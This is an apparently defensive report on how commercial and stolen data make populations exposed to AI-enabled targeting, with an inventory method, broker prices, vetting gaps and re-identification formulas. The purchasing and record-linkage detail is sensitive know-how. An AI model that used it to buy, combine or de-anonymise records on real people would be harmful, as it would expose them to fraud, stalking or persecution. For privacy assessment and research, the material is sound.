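# Population Data and AI-Enabled Targeting: Judging Exposure and Choosing Protections

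## What makes a population legible, and to whom

A population's legibility is how easily an outsider can identify, sort and locate its members from records about them. The term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments rearranged societies so that officials could tax people, conscript them and prevent rebellion. In his account, officials of premodern states knew little about their subjects' wealth, land or whereabouts, and often could not tell one subject from another.

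Permanent surnames helped make populations legible to distant officials. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had a given name, perhaps with a trade or a father's name attached. That was enough for neighbors but of little use to a tax collector from the capital. In a later essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Scott describes how the Florentine government tried in 1427 to record the name, wealth, residence, land and age of every inhabitant. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, so the spread of surnames followed the reach of Florentine officials almost exactly. The census failed, largely because Tuscans understood its purpose and were slow to cooperate. Surnames, land surveys and population registers still spread over the following centuries, along with tax rolls and conscription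 lists that a stranger could use without a local informant.

Such records are useful because they leave out nearly everything about a person. Scott compares them to the work of foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, who counted a forest only as a volume of saleable wood and could therefore survey all of it from a table. A government needs legible residents both to pay disability benefits and to watch its political enemies. The annual census that the Marquis de Vauban proposed to Louis XIV in 1686, in a passage Scott quotes, could have served a relief program or a persecution. It would have counted wealth and poverty by region, and Catholics and Protestants by place of residence.

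### Records that nobody set out to make

Scott's officials had to go out and create their records, but phones, cards, websites and connected devices now produce records as a by-product of ordinary use. These records are usually called digital exhaust, a phrase the data-security researcher Justin Sherman (2025) used in *Protecting U.S. National Security and U.S. Personnel from Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Private firms hold most of them. Some of these firms are data brokers, which sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The data they sell is commercially available information, meaning that anyone can buy it, including governments.

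Scott observed that large companies simplify people much as states do, except that for a company the simplification "must pay". It pays well in online advertising. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, wrote in 2024 that buyers of advertising space have pushed websites and apps to pass on as much user data as possible, especially location, because space sells for more when it comes with a detailed description of the person who will see the ad. This is also harder to resist than the official whom a Florentine could stall at the door, because phone owners have usually never heard of the firm that holds their records.

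### From a phone to a buyer

The route depends on the mobile advertising ID, a string of characters that a phone's operating system assigns to the device and that different apps can read. Companies use it to recognize the device and send it targeted advertisements. The ID contains no name, but it lets a firm join records from unrelated apps into one history. A location record then travels in four steps.

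1. **The owner installs an app and lets it use the phone's location.** The owner's choice has some effect here. The University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, in *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), credits Apple's tracking permission, and to a much lesser extent Google's changes to Android, with restraining access to location data. Collectors responded by concentrating on apps that need location to work, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps.

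2. **The record leaves the phone through a software kit or an auction.** A software development kit is a ready-made component from another company, which the developer builds into the app for extra functions or advertising income. It can potentially read whatever the app can read, including nearby Wi-Fi access points and motion sensors, and its maker receives the data. The auction is called real-time bidding. In the fraction of a second before an advertisement appears, an exchange sends a "bid request" describing the user to dozens or hundreds of bidders. The request includes the advertising ID and, if location sharing is on, precise coordinates. One bidder wins and shows the advertisement, but every bidder has received the data.

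3. **A broker keeps the record and combines it with others.** In its complaint against one broker, *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, the FTC alleged that the company retained data even from auctions it had lost, although the exchanges' terms forbade this. The agency's technology staff add that few technical controls, if any, stop a losing bidder from doing so. The typical raw record on sale was short: an advertising ID, a latitude, a longitude and a time.

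4. **A buyer works out whose phone it is.** Buyers include advertisers, analytics firms, other brokers and government agencies. The place where a phone spends its nights is probably its owner's home, and the place where it spends weekdays is probably a workplace. From there a buyer can build up a pattern of life, meaning the person's routine of places, times and contacts. Some brokers skip the inference and sell a matching service that ties advertising IDs to names and street addresses.

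Martin Gundersen, a journalist at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, traced this route with his own phone in 2020. He installed navigation and weather apps, then used his rights under European data-protection law to ask each company what data it held about him and where it had sent that data. Vice's *How an ICE Contractor Tracks Phones Around the World* reported that the navigation company named two intermediaries, that both supplied the US firm Gravy Analytics, and that Gravy passed his data to its subsidiary Venntel, which sells location data to US law enforcement. The weather app's developer said it was practically impossible for him to know everywhere the data went. One intermediary said its contract barred Gravy from passing its data, even indirectly, to law enforcement or immigration agencies. According to Hackread's *Norweigian researcher exposes how a US firm collected his location data*,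 Gundersen wrote that simple searches on Google and in the phone directory would have identified him as the phone's owner from his home street and workplace.

His case does not show that the data reached a government. Venntel told NRK that it had not shared his data with the US immigration or border agencies. Evidence of government use comes from a document in which US Customs and Border Protection acknowledged using location data from the advertising system to track phones (Cohen and Hongo, 2026, *The Government Uses Targeted Advertising to Track Your Location*).

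Data can also be stolen from a company in the chain. Gravy said an intruder had used a stolen access key to reach its cloud storage, The Record reported in January 2025. The hacked files listed thousands of apps as sources. According to 404 Media's *Candy Crush, Tinder, MyFitnessPal*, members of the advertising industry were probably collecting location data through many of these apps, with or without the developers' knowledge.

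Much of this data is wrong, as the industry itself concedes. Citizen Lab argues that errors hardly matter for targeted surveillance, because 90 percent of a dataset can be flawed so long as the target's device is in it. That is true for someone looking for a single phone, but the flawed records matter to anyone estimating how much of a population is exposed. Such an estimate also can't treat the number of advertising IDs as the number of people.

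### Payments and calls

When someone pays by card, the shop, its payment processor, the card network and the issuing bank each keep some record of the amount, the time and the merchant, and the bank already knows the customer's name. Outsiders tend to get this information later, in processed form. Sherman lists finances and shopping habits among the things brokers sell, though such data can come from loyalty schemes and websites as well as from cards. Outsiders can also get some payment data without a broker. Citizen Lab reports that Tangles, an investigation platform that police forces use, analyzes information from the payment app Venmo.

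A call record is metadata, which is data about a communication without its content. It shows who called whom, when, for how long and from roughly where. The phone company creates it to connect the call and bill for it. Police can obtain it with a legal order, and vendors sell them software for sorting the results. Phone companies have also sold access to customers' locations. The US communications regulator fined AT&T and Verizon for this, and the Supreme Court backed the regulator by eight votes to one in June 2026, according to Techdirt's *location data* coverage. Hackers can get the data too. Sherman cites a US Justice Department report about a hacker working for a Mexican drug cartel in 2018, who used the phone number of an FBI official in Mexico City to obtain the official's calls and movements. Citizen Lab's *Spying Via Your Mobile Phone* (2026) describes how surveillance vendors exploit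 weaknesses in the links between phone networks for the same purpose. A law that dealt only with data brokers would restrict the sale of this data but none of the other ways to get it.

### What turns exposure into harm

In security engineering, a system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can gain something. For a population, it is the obtainable data about its members. Data about one member can also expose others, which a single person's privacy settings do not capture. When police in Tucson, Arizona, used the location system Webloc to find one man's apartment and workplace, they also found those of his romantic partner.

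A large attack surface is still not an injury. Harm needs four things together:

- **data** about the person that the attacker can obtain;
- **identification**, good enough to connect the data to someone the attacker can reach;
- **a means of acting**, such as a message, a threat, a weapon or an official power;
- **a motive** to act against this person, or against people of this kind.

The FTC's complaint mentions a case in which all four conditions were present. A group used precise phone location data to identify by name a Catholic priest who had visited places associated with LGBTQ+ people. The data were for sale, the movements led to a name, the group could act through publicity, and it wanted to expose him. Thousands of other people must have appeared in similar data at similar places without any such consequence, because nobody was looking for them or had a use for what the data showed.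 Targeting, the choice of particular people to act upon, fails if any one condition is missing. Protections can therefore address any of the four, and only the first two concern data.

Different attackers find different conditions hardest to meet. Fraudsters mostly don't care whose money they take, so a working phone number and one convincing detail may be all the identification they need. Stalkers are after a particular person and need an accurate address. Extortionists may also target a particular person, or they may look for people with something to hide. Foreign forces look for soldiers, officials and the people around them to recruit, blackmail or attack. Techdirt's *Enemies Are Exploiting Unregulated Data Broker Location Data To Target And Kill* (2026) concerns the use of this data to attack US troops.

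Governments acting on their own residents can compel records as well as buy them, and can follow up with arrest, deportation or the refusal of a benefit. Citizen Lab names Hungarian domestic intelligence, El Salvador's national police and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement among Webloc's customers. This report counts governments among the attackers without claiming that every use is abusive. Penlink, which sells Webloc, says its customers use its products to find kidnapped children and combat trafficking. Outsiders have trouble checking such statements. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) calls on Congress to make US federal agencies disclose what they buy and how they use it.

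### The disagreement about AI

Nearly all of the methods described above predate current AI. *Out of control*, a 2020 test of ten popular apps by the security company mnemonic, found data going to at least 135 advertising and profiling companies, with the Android advertising ID reaching at least 45. There is dispute over how much changes when the linking and reading can be done by an AI agent, a model that searches, uses tools and takes many steps without being directed at each one.

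On one view, most people were protected mainly by the labor cost of targeting them. An attacker who wants money will pursue someone when p × G > c, where p is the chance of success, G is the gain, and c is the cost of finding, studying and approaching that person. For an ordinary person, p × G is small. When c included hours of an investigator's time, it usually exceeded p × G, so the attacker went after someone richer or sent everyone the same crude message. If an AI agent can study people for very little money, c falls and many more people become worth targeting, even if no new data about them has leaked. Governments do not choose targets by profit, but they too have had more records than their analysts could read. Sherman's testimony supports the direction of this change. He describes cheap, partly automated tools for combining datasets and re-identifying the people in them, and says AI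 is accelerating the trend, though he does not say there by how much.

The opposing view is that the damage was done long ago. American Affairs' *Data-Broke* (2025) argues that foreign adversaries already have a composite picture of American military and intelligence staff after the thefts from the US government's personnel office and the credit bureau Equifax, and the Salt Typhoon intrusions. It adds that there is little need to steal what the data market sells cheaply. On this view, the remaining obstacles are in acting on the data, and cheaper analysis does little to remove them. A fraudster must still get a victim to pay and then move the money past a bank, a stalker must still travel, and a government must still send officers and, in some places, persuade a judge.

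The *Data-Broke* evidence only partly answers the labor-cost argument, because it concerns people whom a foreign intelligence service would always have paid analysts to study. It shows that valuable targets were exposed before AI agents arrived, but leaves open what happens to a school secretary or a retired plumber. The labor-cost argument is also incomplete, because c includes more than the cost of reading. If most of the expense was in approaching the target or getting away afterward, a free dossier changes little. The answer therefore depends on which of the four conditions was scarce for a given attacker and a given group of people, and it may well be different for fraud than for stalking or deportation.

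An assessment therefore begins by listing the data outsiders can obtain, then measures how easily the data single people out and what AI agents add. Next it considers the harms separately, starting with fraud, then coercion, stalking and physical attack, and then the acts of governments that buy and combine records. It chooses among data minimization, differential privacy and broker regulation and applies them only after examining these harms, then checks how much exposure is left.

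## Listing the data that exist and who can obtain them

An inventory is a table with one row for each type of data about the population. Its columns list who holds the data, how an outsider can get them, what they cost, how recent they are, and whether they are linked to names. The means of access and the price indicate which attackers can get the data, since a fraudster may have a few hundred dollars but can't obtain a court order. The age of the data and the presence of names indicate how much more work an attacker must do to reach someone.

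The best evidence for an entry is an actual purchase of the data, followed by a document from a court, a regulator or a leak. A broker's own advertising is the weakest evidence, because brokers gain by exaggerating how many people they cover. Where there is no evidence, the right entry is "unknown", not "none".

### Buying the data

The best evidence on price is a year-long study at Duke University, *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*. Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) searched the websites of 533 registered brokers for words such as "military" and "veteran", then approached 12 brokers as customers. They first wrote from a US web domain, then returned to the brokers that had sold to them, using a .asia domain and a Singaporean internet address. They told no lies, but they gave only first names on the phone and called themselves market researchers.

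Three brokers sold to the team through both domains. For $10,294, the team received eight datasets with 49,999 records, at 12 to 32 cents per record. Every record included a name, a home address and an email address. Some also had net worth, credit rating, religion or the ages of children, and one dataset of 15,000 people had checkboxes for 15 health conditions. One broker quoted an extra half a cent per person for age and 1.5 cents for a credit rating. Another charged 20 cents per person for basic contact details on 2,500 people, but one cent per person for 1.5 million or more.

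The brokers vetted buyers inconsistently. Two objected that the team was not a verified company. Another asked to verify the team's identity by phone, then let the team skip the check by paying by wire transfer. One refused to supply health data on the armed services, which a competitor had sold to the team. A population's exposure depends on the least careful seller, because a buyer refused by one broker can try another.

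The study doesn't show what share of the industry would sell, because the team chose brokers that seemed likely to have the data. The team also didn't check the records against the people they described, and some looked doubtful. In one dataset 51 percent of the service members were women, compared with about 17 percent in the real force, and in another some entries gave two children in one column and three in the next. The invoices carried a Duke postal address, which might have reassured a careful seller, although only one broker asked about it. Sherman argued in The Record's *Data brokers are selling US service members’ secrets, researchers find* that the purchases were "kind of the floor" of what a foreign actor could do, because spies are free to lie and set up shell companies.

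The team did not buy location data, but one broker told them it held coordinates from phone apps, between five days and three years old, stored under "anonymous" device IDs. It also offered to take a list of named people and add habits and interests inferred from their movements. Sherman and colleagues conclude that the broker could match device IDs to names internally.

All these prices date from 2023, so anyone drawing up an inventory now should ask for new quotes. Several brokers gave the Duke team quotes without making a sale.

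### Files that brokers keep

Besides making test purchases to see what a stranger can get, people can request their own files to see what a broker holds. Several US states now give residents this right, and Consumer Reports asked volunteers to use it. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) examined files from Acxiom, one of the largest brokers. An Oregon woman received 58 pages on her income, education, work and spending, with the coordinates of her home. She said much of it was wrong. Across the files, Acxiom had predictions in more than 3,000 categories, including alcohol use, body mass index and the chance of going short of food. The files also listed more than 100 companies that had bought the data, including large insurers and banks.

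Broker files can contain identifiers that link a person to other records. The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here's what's in them* (2026) lists Social Security numbers, phone advertising IDs, home internet addresses and vehicle identification numbers. It also reports that Acxiom claims to have profiles of roughly 95 percent of US adults, and that one broker's report contained six different guesses at one person's age.

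These files come from volunteers and from the brokers that answered requests for them. Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* found that a third of data brokers failed to fulfill such requests, so the least cooperative firms are missing from the files.

Not everyone can buy the data a broker holds. Acxiom says that it provides no data to individual consumers and that its business clients must sign a contract governing use, so a stalker would have to look elsewhere. But contracts protect people only if the seller cares who the client is. The Justice Department charged Epsilon, another large broker, with knowingly selling data on millions of elderly Americans to criminal scammers over a decade, according to *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group.

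### Sales reported to California

California requires data brokers to register and, since 2026, to report certain kinds of buyer. The registry published in March 2026 lists more than 500 firms, including General Motors and T-Mobile, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026). EPIC found 33 that reported selling data to a "foreign actor", or sharing data with one, in 2025. The term covers the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and any company based in those countries or organized under their laws. The count therefore does not separate brokers that sold to a government from those that sold only to private companies, such as a marketing firm in Shanghai.

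After EPIC published the names, seven of the 33 contacted it to say that they had misreported and had made no such sales. Five of the original 33 had reported collecting precise location. Two of those five were among the seven, and one of the two added that it did not collect precise location. That leaves 26 undisputed filings, including three that report collecting precise location, though undisputed filings may also be wrong. EPIC points out that brokers could also have failed to report sales they made.

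The filings do not show which data went to which buyer, or how many people the data covered. They are enough to list "some US brokers report foreign customers" in an inventory, but not to claim that a foreign government has bought data on the movements of a particular town's residents.

### Theft

Rules on data sales do not control who obtains stolen data. Hackers stole files from the location broker Gravy Analytics, posted some of them in January 2025, and threatened to release the rest unless the company paid a ransom. Gravy collected more than 17 billion signals a day from over a billion devices, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). TechRadar's *Privacy of millions worldwide compromised as huge data location broker got hacked* reports that the breach affected more than 146,000 devices in Norway, where data-protection law is stricter than in the United States.

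*These Pregnancy Apps May Be Sources for a Location Data Broker* (Sherman, 2025) reports that pregnancy and period trackers are among the apps that appear to be listed as sources in the stolen files. A record linking a phone to a pregnancy app reveals something about the owner's health even without coordinates, and a record showing that use stopped after two months may reveal more.

Call records have also leaked on a large scale. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers linked to the Chinese state, commonly known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telecommunications companies and stolen customers' call records. The hackers had also intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. A foreign government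 can therefore steal data that only a court order should release, so an inventory that lists "legal order" as the only route to call records is wrong.

Data-broker breaches also cost people billions of dollars, according to *Opt-Out Obstacles* (2026), by the Minority of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee.

### Cars and AI assistants

Connected cars can produce more detailed location data than phones do. Sherman's Senate testimony describes allegations that General Motors and its OnStar service collected and sold the locations of millions of vehicles, recorded every three seconds after ignition. At that rate, a 20-minute drive produces 400 points, and a trip identifier links them into one route. The FTC took action against GM in January 2025. GM is still listed in California's 2026 data broker registry, but that doesn't establish that it still sells location data.

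Conversations with AI assistants are a newer source. People ask assistants about illnesses, debts, marriages and legal trouble, so one account can hold in plain sentences what a broker would have to infer from purchases. The AI company keeps the text, usually under an account with an email address or phone number. Outsiders have already reached such text by two routes:

- **Purchase.** In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that browser extensions with about eight million users had been copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants and passing them to an affiliated data broker.
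- **Legal order.** In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, as evidence in a copyright suit.

Removing account details doesn't remove what people wrote about themselves, so "no name attached" would be an unsafe entry for this row.

### The completed table

The table gives the general position in the United States. The prices are the 2023 quotes and purchases of Sherman and colleagues.

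| Data | Holder | Route for an outsider | Price | Freshness | Name attached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone location | Apps, advertising firms, location brokers | Purchase, breach, legal order | Unknown; one broker wanted a confidentiality agreement before discussing it | Five days to three years old at one broker | No, but an advertising ID |
| Call and message metadata | Phone companies | Legal order, breach | No ordinary retail price | Up to the day of the order or theft | Phone number; the company knows the subscriber |
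| Transactions | Banks, card networks, shops; brokers hold estimates | Purchase of estimates, legal order, breach | 1 cent extra for income, 1.5 cents for credit rating | Several years of spending in some broker files | Yes |
| Home address and relatives | Public registers, people-search sites, brokers | Public search, purchase, breach | 1 to 32 cents | Monthly updates, by one seller's account | Yes |
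| Public posts and photos | Platforms, search engines, firms that copy websites | Public search, purchase | Free to view | Minutes to many years old | Often; otherwise a pseudonym |
| Connected-car data | Carmakers and their data customers | Purchase, breach, legal order | Unknown | Every three seconds in the General Motors case | Vehicle number, which leads to an owner |
| AI-assistant conversations | AI companies, some browser extensions | Purchase, legal order, breach | Unknown | Current, and as far back as the holder keeps them | Usually an account; the text may name people |

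### An invented town

Suppose an American town has 100,000 residents, of whom 78,000 are adults. If Acxiom's claim of 95 percent coverage holds there, it has profiles of about 74,100 of them. At the 2023 bulk rate of 7 cents a person, a contact list of that size would cost $5,187. Adding age, income and credit rating at 3 cents a person would cost another $2,223, for a total of about $7,400. This estimate combines two brokers' prices for lists of military personnel, so it is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Even at ten times the price, a small criminal group could afford the list.

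The location row is much less certain. Norway has about 5.6 million people, so the Gravy breach affected roughly 26 devices per 1,000 residents. At the same rate, the town would have 2,600 exposed devices. In the United States, however, Gravy collects location data on hundreds of millions of people, according to Sherman. Even 200 million would be nearly 60 percent of the population, or about 59,000 people in the town. Both figures belong in the cell with their sources, and they shouldn't be averaged, because the first is based on devices exposed by a theft in Norway and the second on the number of people whose data a broker collects in the United States.

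Phone companies hold call records for almost every resident with a phone. A local fraudster can't buy these records, but one break-in to a company's systems could expose the whole town's. For cars, the assessor needs the number of connected vehicles by make. If 6,000 cars of one make each took two 20-minute trips a day and reported their location every three seconds, the maker would receive 4.8 million locations daily.

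A random sample can be used to estimate the share of residents whose posts and photos a stranger can find, which brokers' brochures don't give. If searchers find usable public material on 120 of 200 randomly chosen residents who agree to take part, the estimate is 60 percent, plus or minus about 7 percentage points. The estimate will be less reliable if the most private people decline. A survey can estimate the number of people using AI assistants in the same way, and should include a question about browser extensions.

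### Common mistakes

A list that includes only data with names leaves out most phone location data. Of the 33 brokers in EPIC's list, 32 reported collecting personal information together with device IDs. For any row marked "no name", the person making the list can check whether another row supplies one. In the invented town, the $5,187 contact list contains home addresses, which would link the place where a phone stays each night to a name, or at least to a household.

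Records about relatives and contacts also belong in the inventory. The Duke team bought a list of 5,000 friends and relatives of military personnel, and a call record always concerns at least two people. If a nurse in the town deletes her broker profile but her husband keeps his, their address is still for sale. An inventory based on who has a smartphone or an account would also miss the children whose ages and sexes brokers list under a parent's name.

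Old data stay useful for years because people rarely change their home or workplace. If a tenth of residents move each year, 73 percent of addresses are still right after three years (0.9³) and 59 percent after five. Birth dates never change. A three-year-old location history is a poor guide to where someone will be at a given hour, but it probably still shows where they live. The freshness column should therefore give both the age of the record and how quickly that kind of fact goes out of date.

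## Measuring how easily records single people out

A row marked "no name attached" in the inventory may still fit only one person. Postcode, birth date and sex don't identify anyone on their own, but together they often match a single resident. Such details are called quasi-identifiers, and using them to link a nameless record to a real person is called re-identification. How well this works depends mainly on how rare the combination is in the population the record was drawn from.

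### Bits and expected matches

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates in half. Singling out one person in the United States, which has roughly 340 million people, takes log2(340,000,000), or about 28.3, bits. Hayes (2014), in the magazine American Scientist, calculated a figure of about 33 for the whole world. A detail shared by a fraction p of people supplies −log2(p) bits, so sex supplies about one and a birthday without the year about 8.5. The mathematician John Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, puts the total for US postcode, sex and full birth date at 29.7 bits. That is more than the 28.3 needed to single out one American, but many Americans still can't be identified from these three details because people are spread unevenly over postcodes and ages.

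For practical work, it is easier to count people. The expected number of matches is N × p1 × p2 × p3, where N is the population and each p is the share of people who fit one detail. In a city of 500,000, for example, 1 person in 500 might live in the target's home map cell, 1 in 400 might work in the target's work cell, and 1 in 50 might use the target's gym. The home cell by itself leaves 1,000 expected matches, home and work together leave 2.5, and all three details leave 0.05.

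If the attacker already knows that the target lives in the city, 0.05 is roughly the expected number of other people who fit, so there is about a 95 percent chance that nobody else does. With only home and work, that chance is about 8 percent.

The multiplication assumes that the details are independent, but often they aren't. People choose a gym near home or the office, for example. If half of those who share the target's home and work cells also use the same gym, the last factor is 1/2 instead of 1/50, and 1.25 people remain, 25 times as many as before. The correct factor is always the share of people with that detail among those who fit the earlier ones.

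Estimates can also understate how easily people can be identified. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes a Chicago postcode that consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. A birth year of 1954, common almost everywhere else, was nearly enough to identify someone there. Researchers therefore prefer to count combinations in real data where they can.

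### Postcode, birth date and sex

Latanya Sweeney, then at Carnegie Mellon University, used the 1990 US census to compare the number of residents in each age group in each five-digit postcode with the number of birth dates they could have. She estimated that postcode, sex and full birth date were likely to make 87 percent of the population unique, or 216 million of 248 million people. The share was 53 percent when she used town instead of postcode, and 18 percent when she used county.

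Sweeney also bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave the name, address, postcode, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Hospital records released for statistical purposes had three of the same fields but no names. She compared the two and found the records of William Weld, a former governor of the state, who confirmed that they were his.

The 87 percent is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation with census counts for each sex and single year of age, assuming that births fall evenly over the year. He found 61 percent for 1990 and 63 percent for 2000. He could not establish why Sweeney's figure was higher, but suspected that the 1990 tables gave ages by postcode only in five-year bands. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own later project, describes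 the 87 percent as a maximum. Golle's figures for 2000 show how much depends on the exact date:

| Known besides sex | With five-digit postcode | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.2% unique | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

The median person under 50 shared a postcode, sex and birth year with about 200 people. Older people shared theirs with fewer, and the proportion with a unique combination rose quickly after age 50.

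### Ratings, movements and payments

A census form has a few fields that everyone fills in, but a record of behavior has thousands of possible entries and each person has only a handful of them, so two people's records rarely look alike. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) used this to identify individual records in film ratings that Netflix had published, without names, for 500,000 subscribers. Their algorithm scored every record by how well it matched what an attacker knew about a subscriber, and returned nothing if no score was good enough. Between two and eight ratings were usually enough to identify a record, even with dates up to 14 days off and some of the ratings wrong. Using public ratings on the Internet Movie Database, they found the Netflix records of known users, which revealed the users' apparent political preferences.

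The usual measure for movement records is unicity, the share of people in a dataset who can be singled out from a given number of known points, each a place and a time. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of phone data on 1.5 million people, with each person's position recorded hourly to the nearest antenna. Four points singled out 95 percent of them. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) examined 100,000 Japanese traces, in which one point singled out 13 percent of people and two points singled out 97 percent. A unicity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of points, their precision and the size of the dataset.

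De Montjoye and colleagues also made their data coarser to see how quickly uniqueness fell. It fell approximately as the tenth root of the resolution, so data k times coarser keep about k^(−1/10) of their uniqueness. Making the data ten times coarser keeps 79 percent of it, which would lower a rate of 95 percent to about 75 percent. Halving uniqueness would require data 2^10, or 1,024, times coarser. If a publisher coarsened only the time, an hourly stamp would have to become a window of about six weeks, which would be too coarse for most uses of location data. The law is a fitted approximation, so figures at such extremes are rough. *There goes Wally* (2018) also found that coarser data offered limited protection, using a different test. Given a person's whole day of movements, it put the chance of a unique match above 90 percent even for areas up to 5 km across, however coarse the times.

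Card payments can single people out much as movement records do. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) analysed three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops, dated to the day. Suppose someone knows that a customer paid at a certain bakery on 23 September and at a certain restaurant the next day. If only one card in the data fits both payments, its record shows everything else the customer bought. Four such payments singled out 90 percent of people, and knowing the approximate price of each raised unicity by 22 percent on average. The team then grouped shops 350 at a time, widened each date to 15 days and kept only broad price bands. With these coarser data, four payments singled out fewer than 15 percent of people, but ten singled out more than 80 percent.

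Telephone metadata raise a different problem, because a phone number is already unique and only has to be looked up. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University collected call and text records from volunteers for *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016). They found the numbers easy to re-identify. They could also infer locations, relationships and sensitive facts from the records, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016), and they tested their inferences against Facebook data. They call their dataset small and unrepresentative in a passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2016), so the study is better evidence that such inferences work than of how often they would work across a country.

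### Unique in which population?

Specialists in statistical disclosure control, the practice of publishing data about people without exposing them, objected to how people read these results. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer replied to the card study in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018). In the supplementary materials to their comment (2015), they call unicity a new word for the old idea of uniqueness and complain about the "bold media statements" that followed.

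The statistical objection is that a person who is unique in a sample may not be unique in the population. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers and publishes the records of 1,000, and one person in 50,000 has a certain combination of details. Anyone in the sample with that combination will nearly always look unique among the 1,000, but about two other customers would be expected to share it. An employer who finds one matching record may well have someone else's record. Hayes reports that the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones made a related point about Weld. Proving uniqueness requires a "perfect population register", and a voter list omits everyone who isn't registered.

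In practice, an attacker also needs data with names to match the records against. The bakery visit singles out a card only for an attacker who knows who was there.

The second objection matters more for some types of data than for others. It is weak for phone location data, because a phone's nightly position gives an address and brokers sell names with addresses for cents. Public posts can also link a record to a name. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) describes how researchers used tweets by an Australian state politician, Mr Carbines, about being at stations to find his travel card in published transport data. The dates of two trips matched his card and one other, and a third trip ruled out the other card. Grocery receipts are harder to match to a person, because few people publish their shopping and an outsider would have to watch them at the till.

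### Estimating whether a match is right

The sampling objection has a more direct answer, which is to calculate the chance that a match is correct. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, use two formulas. If a fraction p of people have a given combination, the chance that a person with it is unique among n people is

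ξ = (1 − p)^(n − 1)

and the chance that a match to that person is correct is

κ = [1 − (1 − p)^n] / (n × p).

κ is larger than ξ because a guess between two candidates is still right half the time. In the city above, home and work give n × p = 2.5, so ξ is 8 percent and κ is 37 percent. Adding the gym, if it really is independent, raises ξ to 95 percent and κ to 98 percent.

Estimating p is hard because a combination may appear only once in the sample or not at all. Rocher and colleagues used a statistical model called a Gaussian copula, which estimates how common each value is and how strongly the details go together. It therefore also accounts for the dependence that makes simple multiplication inaccurate. They tested it on 210 populations built from census and survey data. With only 1 percent of the records, its estimate of the share of unique people was off by about 4 percentage points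 on average. Among people whose estimated chance of being unique was above 95 percent, about 7 percent were not unique.

The model estimated a 58 percent chance that Weld was unique and a 77 percent chance that Sweeney had identified him correctly. If the hospital records had included his five children, the second figure would have been 99.8 percent. With 15 demographic details, 99.98 percent of people in Massachusetts would be unique, a result the paper's abstract extends to all Americans.

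This refutes the claim that publishing a sample gives everyone in it plausible deniability, but it does not show that attackers have 15 correct details about most people. Broker files are full of errors, as the six guesses at one person's age showed, and a single wrong value prevents an exact match. A trial with volunteers suggests how the two limits combine. Sweeney and two colleagues took 579 files that included postcode, sex and birth date from the Personal Genome Project, where people post their genetic data. Hayes reports that they matched 130 of the files to unique entries in voter lists, and that the project's administrators confirmed at least 121 of the names. About 93 percent of the matches were therefore right, but these correct matches covered only 21 percent of the files.

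### From a small test to a whole country

Most tests use far fewer people than an attacker would have to search. A method that picks the right person out of 100 may fail among a million, because more people means more near-doubles. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, offer a way to forecast the decline. The expected share of correct matches among n people is

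κ(n) = (1 / nd) × [Γ(1 + α) × Γ(n + d + α) / (Γ(d + α) × Γ(n + α)) − α]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and d and α are two numbers fitted to the results of small tests. Together they describe how much information the details carry on average and how unevenly it is spread. If a technique is right 99 percent of the time among 100 people and 80 percent among 1,000, the forecast for 10,000 is 21 percent. Someone who extended the first two results by eye would probably have guessed much higher.

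The team checked the law against 476 measured curves. For a population ten times larger than the one tested, the typical error was 5.1 percentage points for exact matching of fixed details and 3.6 for data points such as app lists or calls. The error was 10.2 points for machine-learning methods that match approximate data, so forecasts for those methods need wide margins. When the test covered only 1 percent of the population, the errors ranged from about 10 to 18 points.

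Forecasts of how well people can be identified in larger populations differ greatly between techniques. One face-recognition system is forecast to pick the right person out of 7.53 billion from a single photograph 62 percent of the time. A method for recognizing authors by their style, tested on 500 writers, loses most of its accuracy beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates, although language models can now match free text in other ways. Location data remain identifying in large populations. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar and colleagues, 2021) extrapolates from phone records of a million people to 20 million and finds that four location points would still single out at least 73 percent of people, and five points at least 90 percent.

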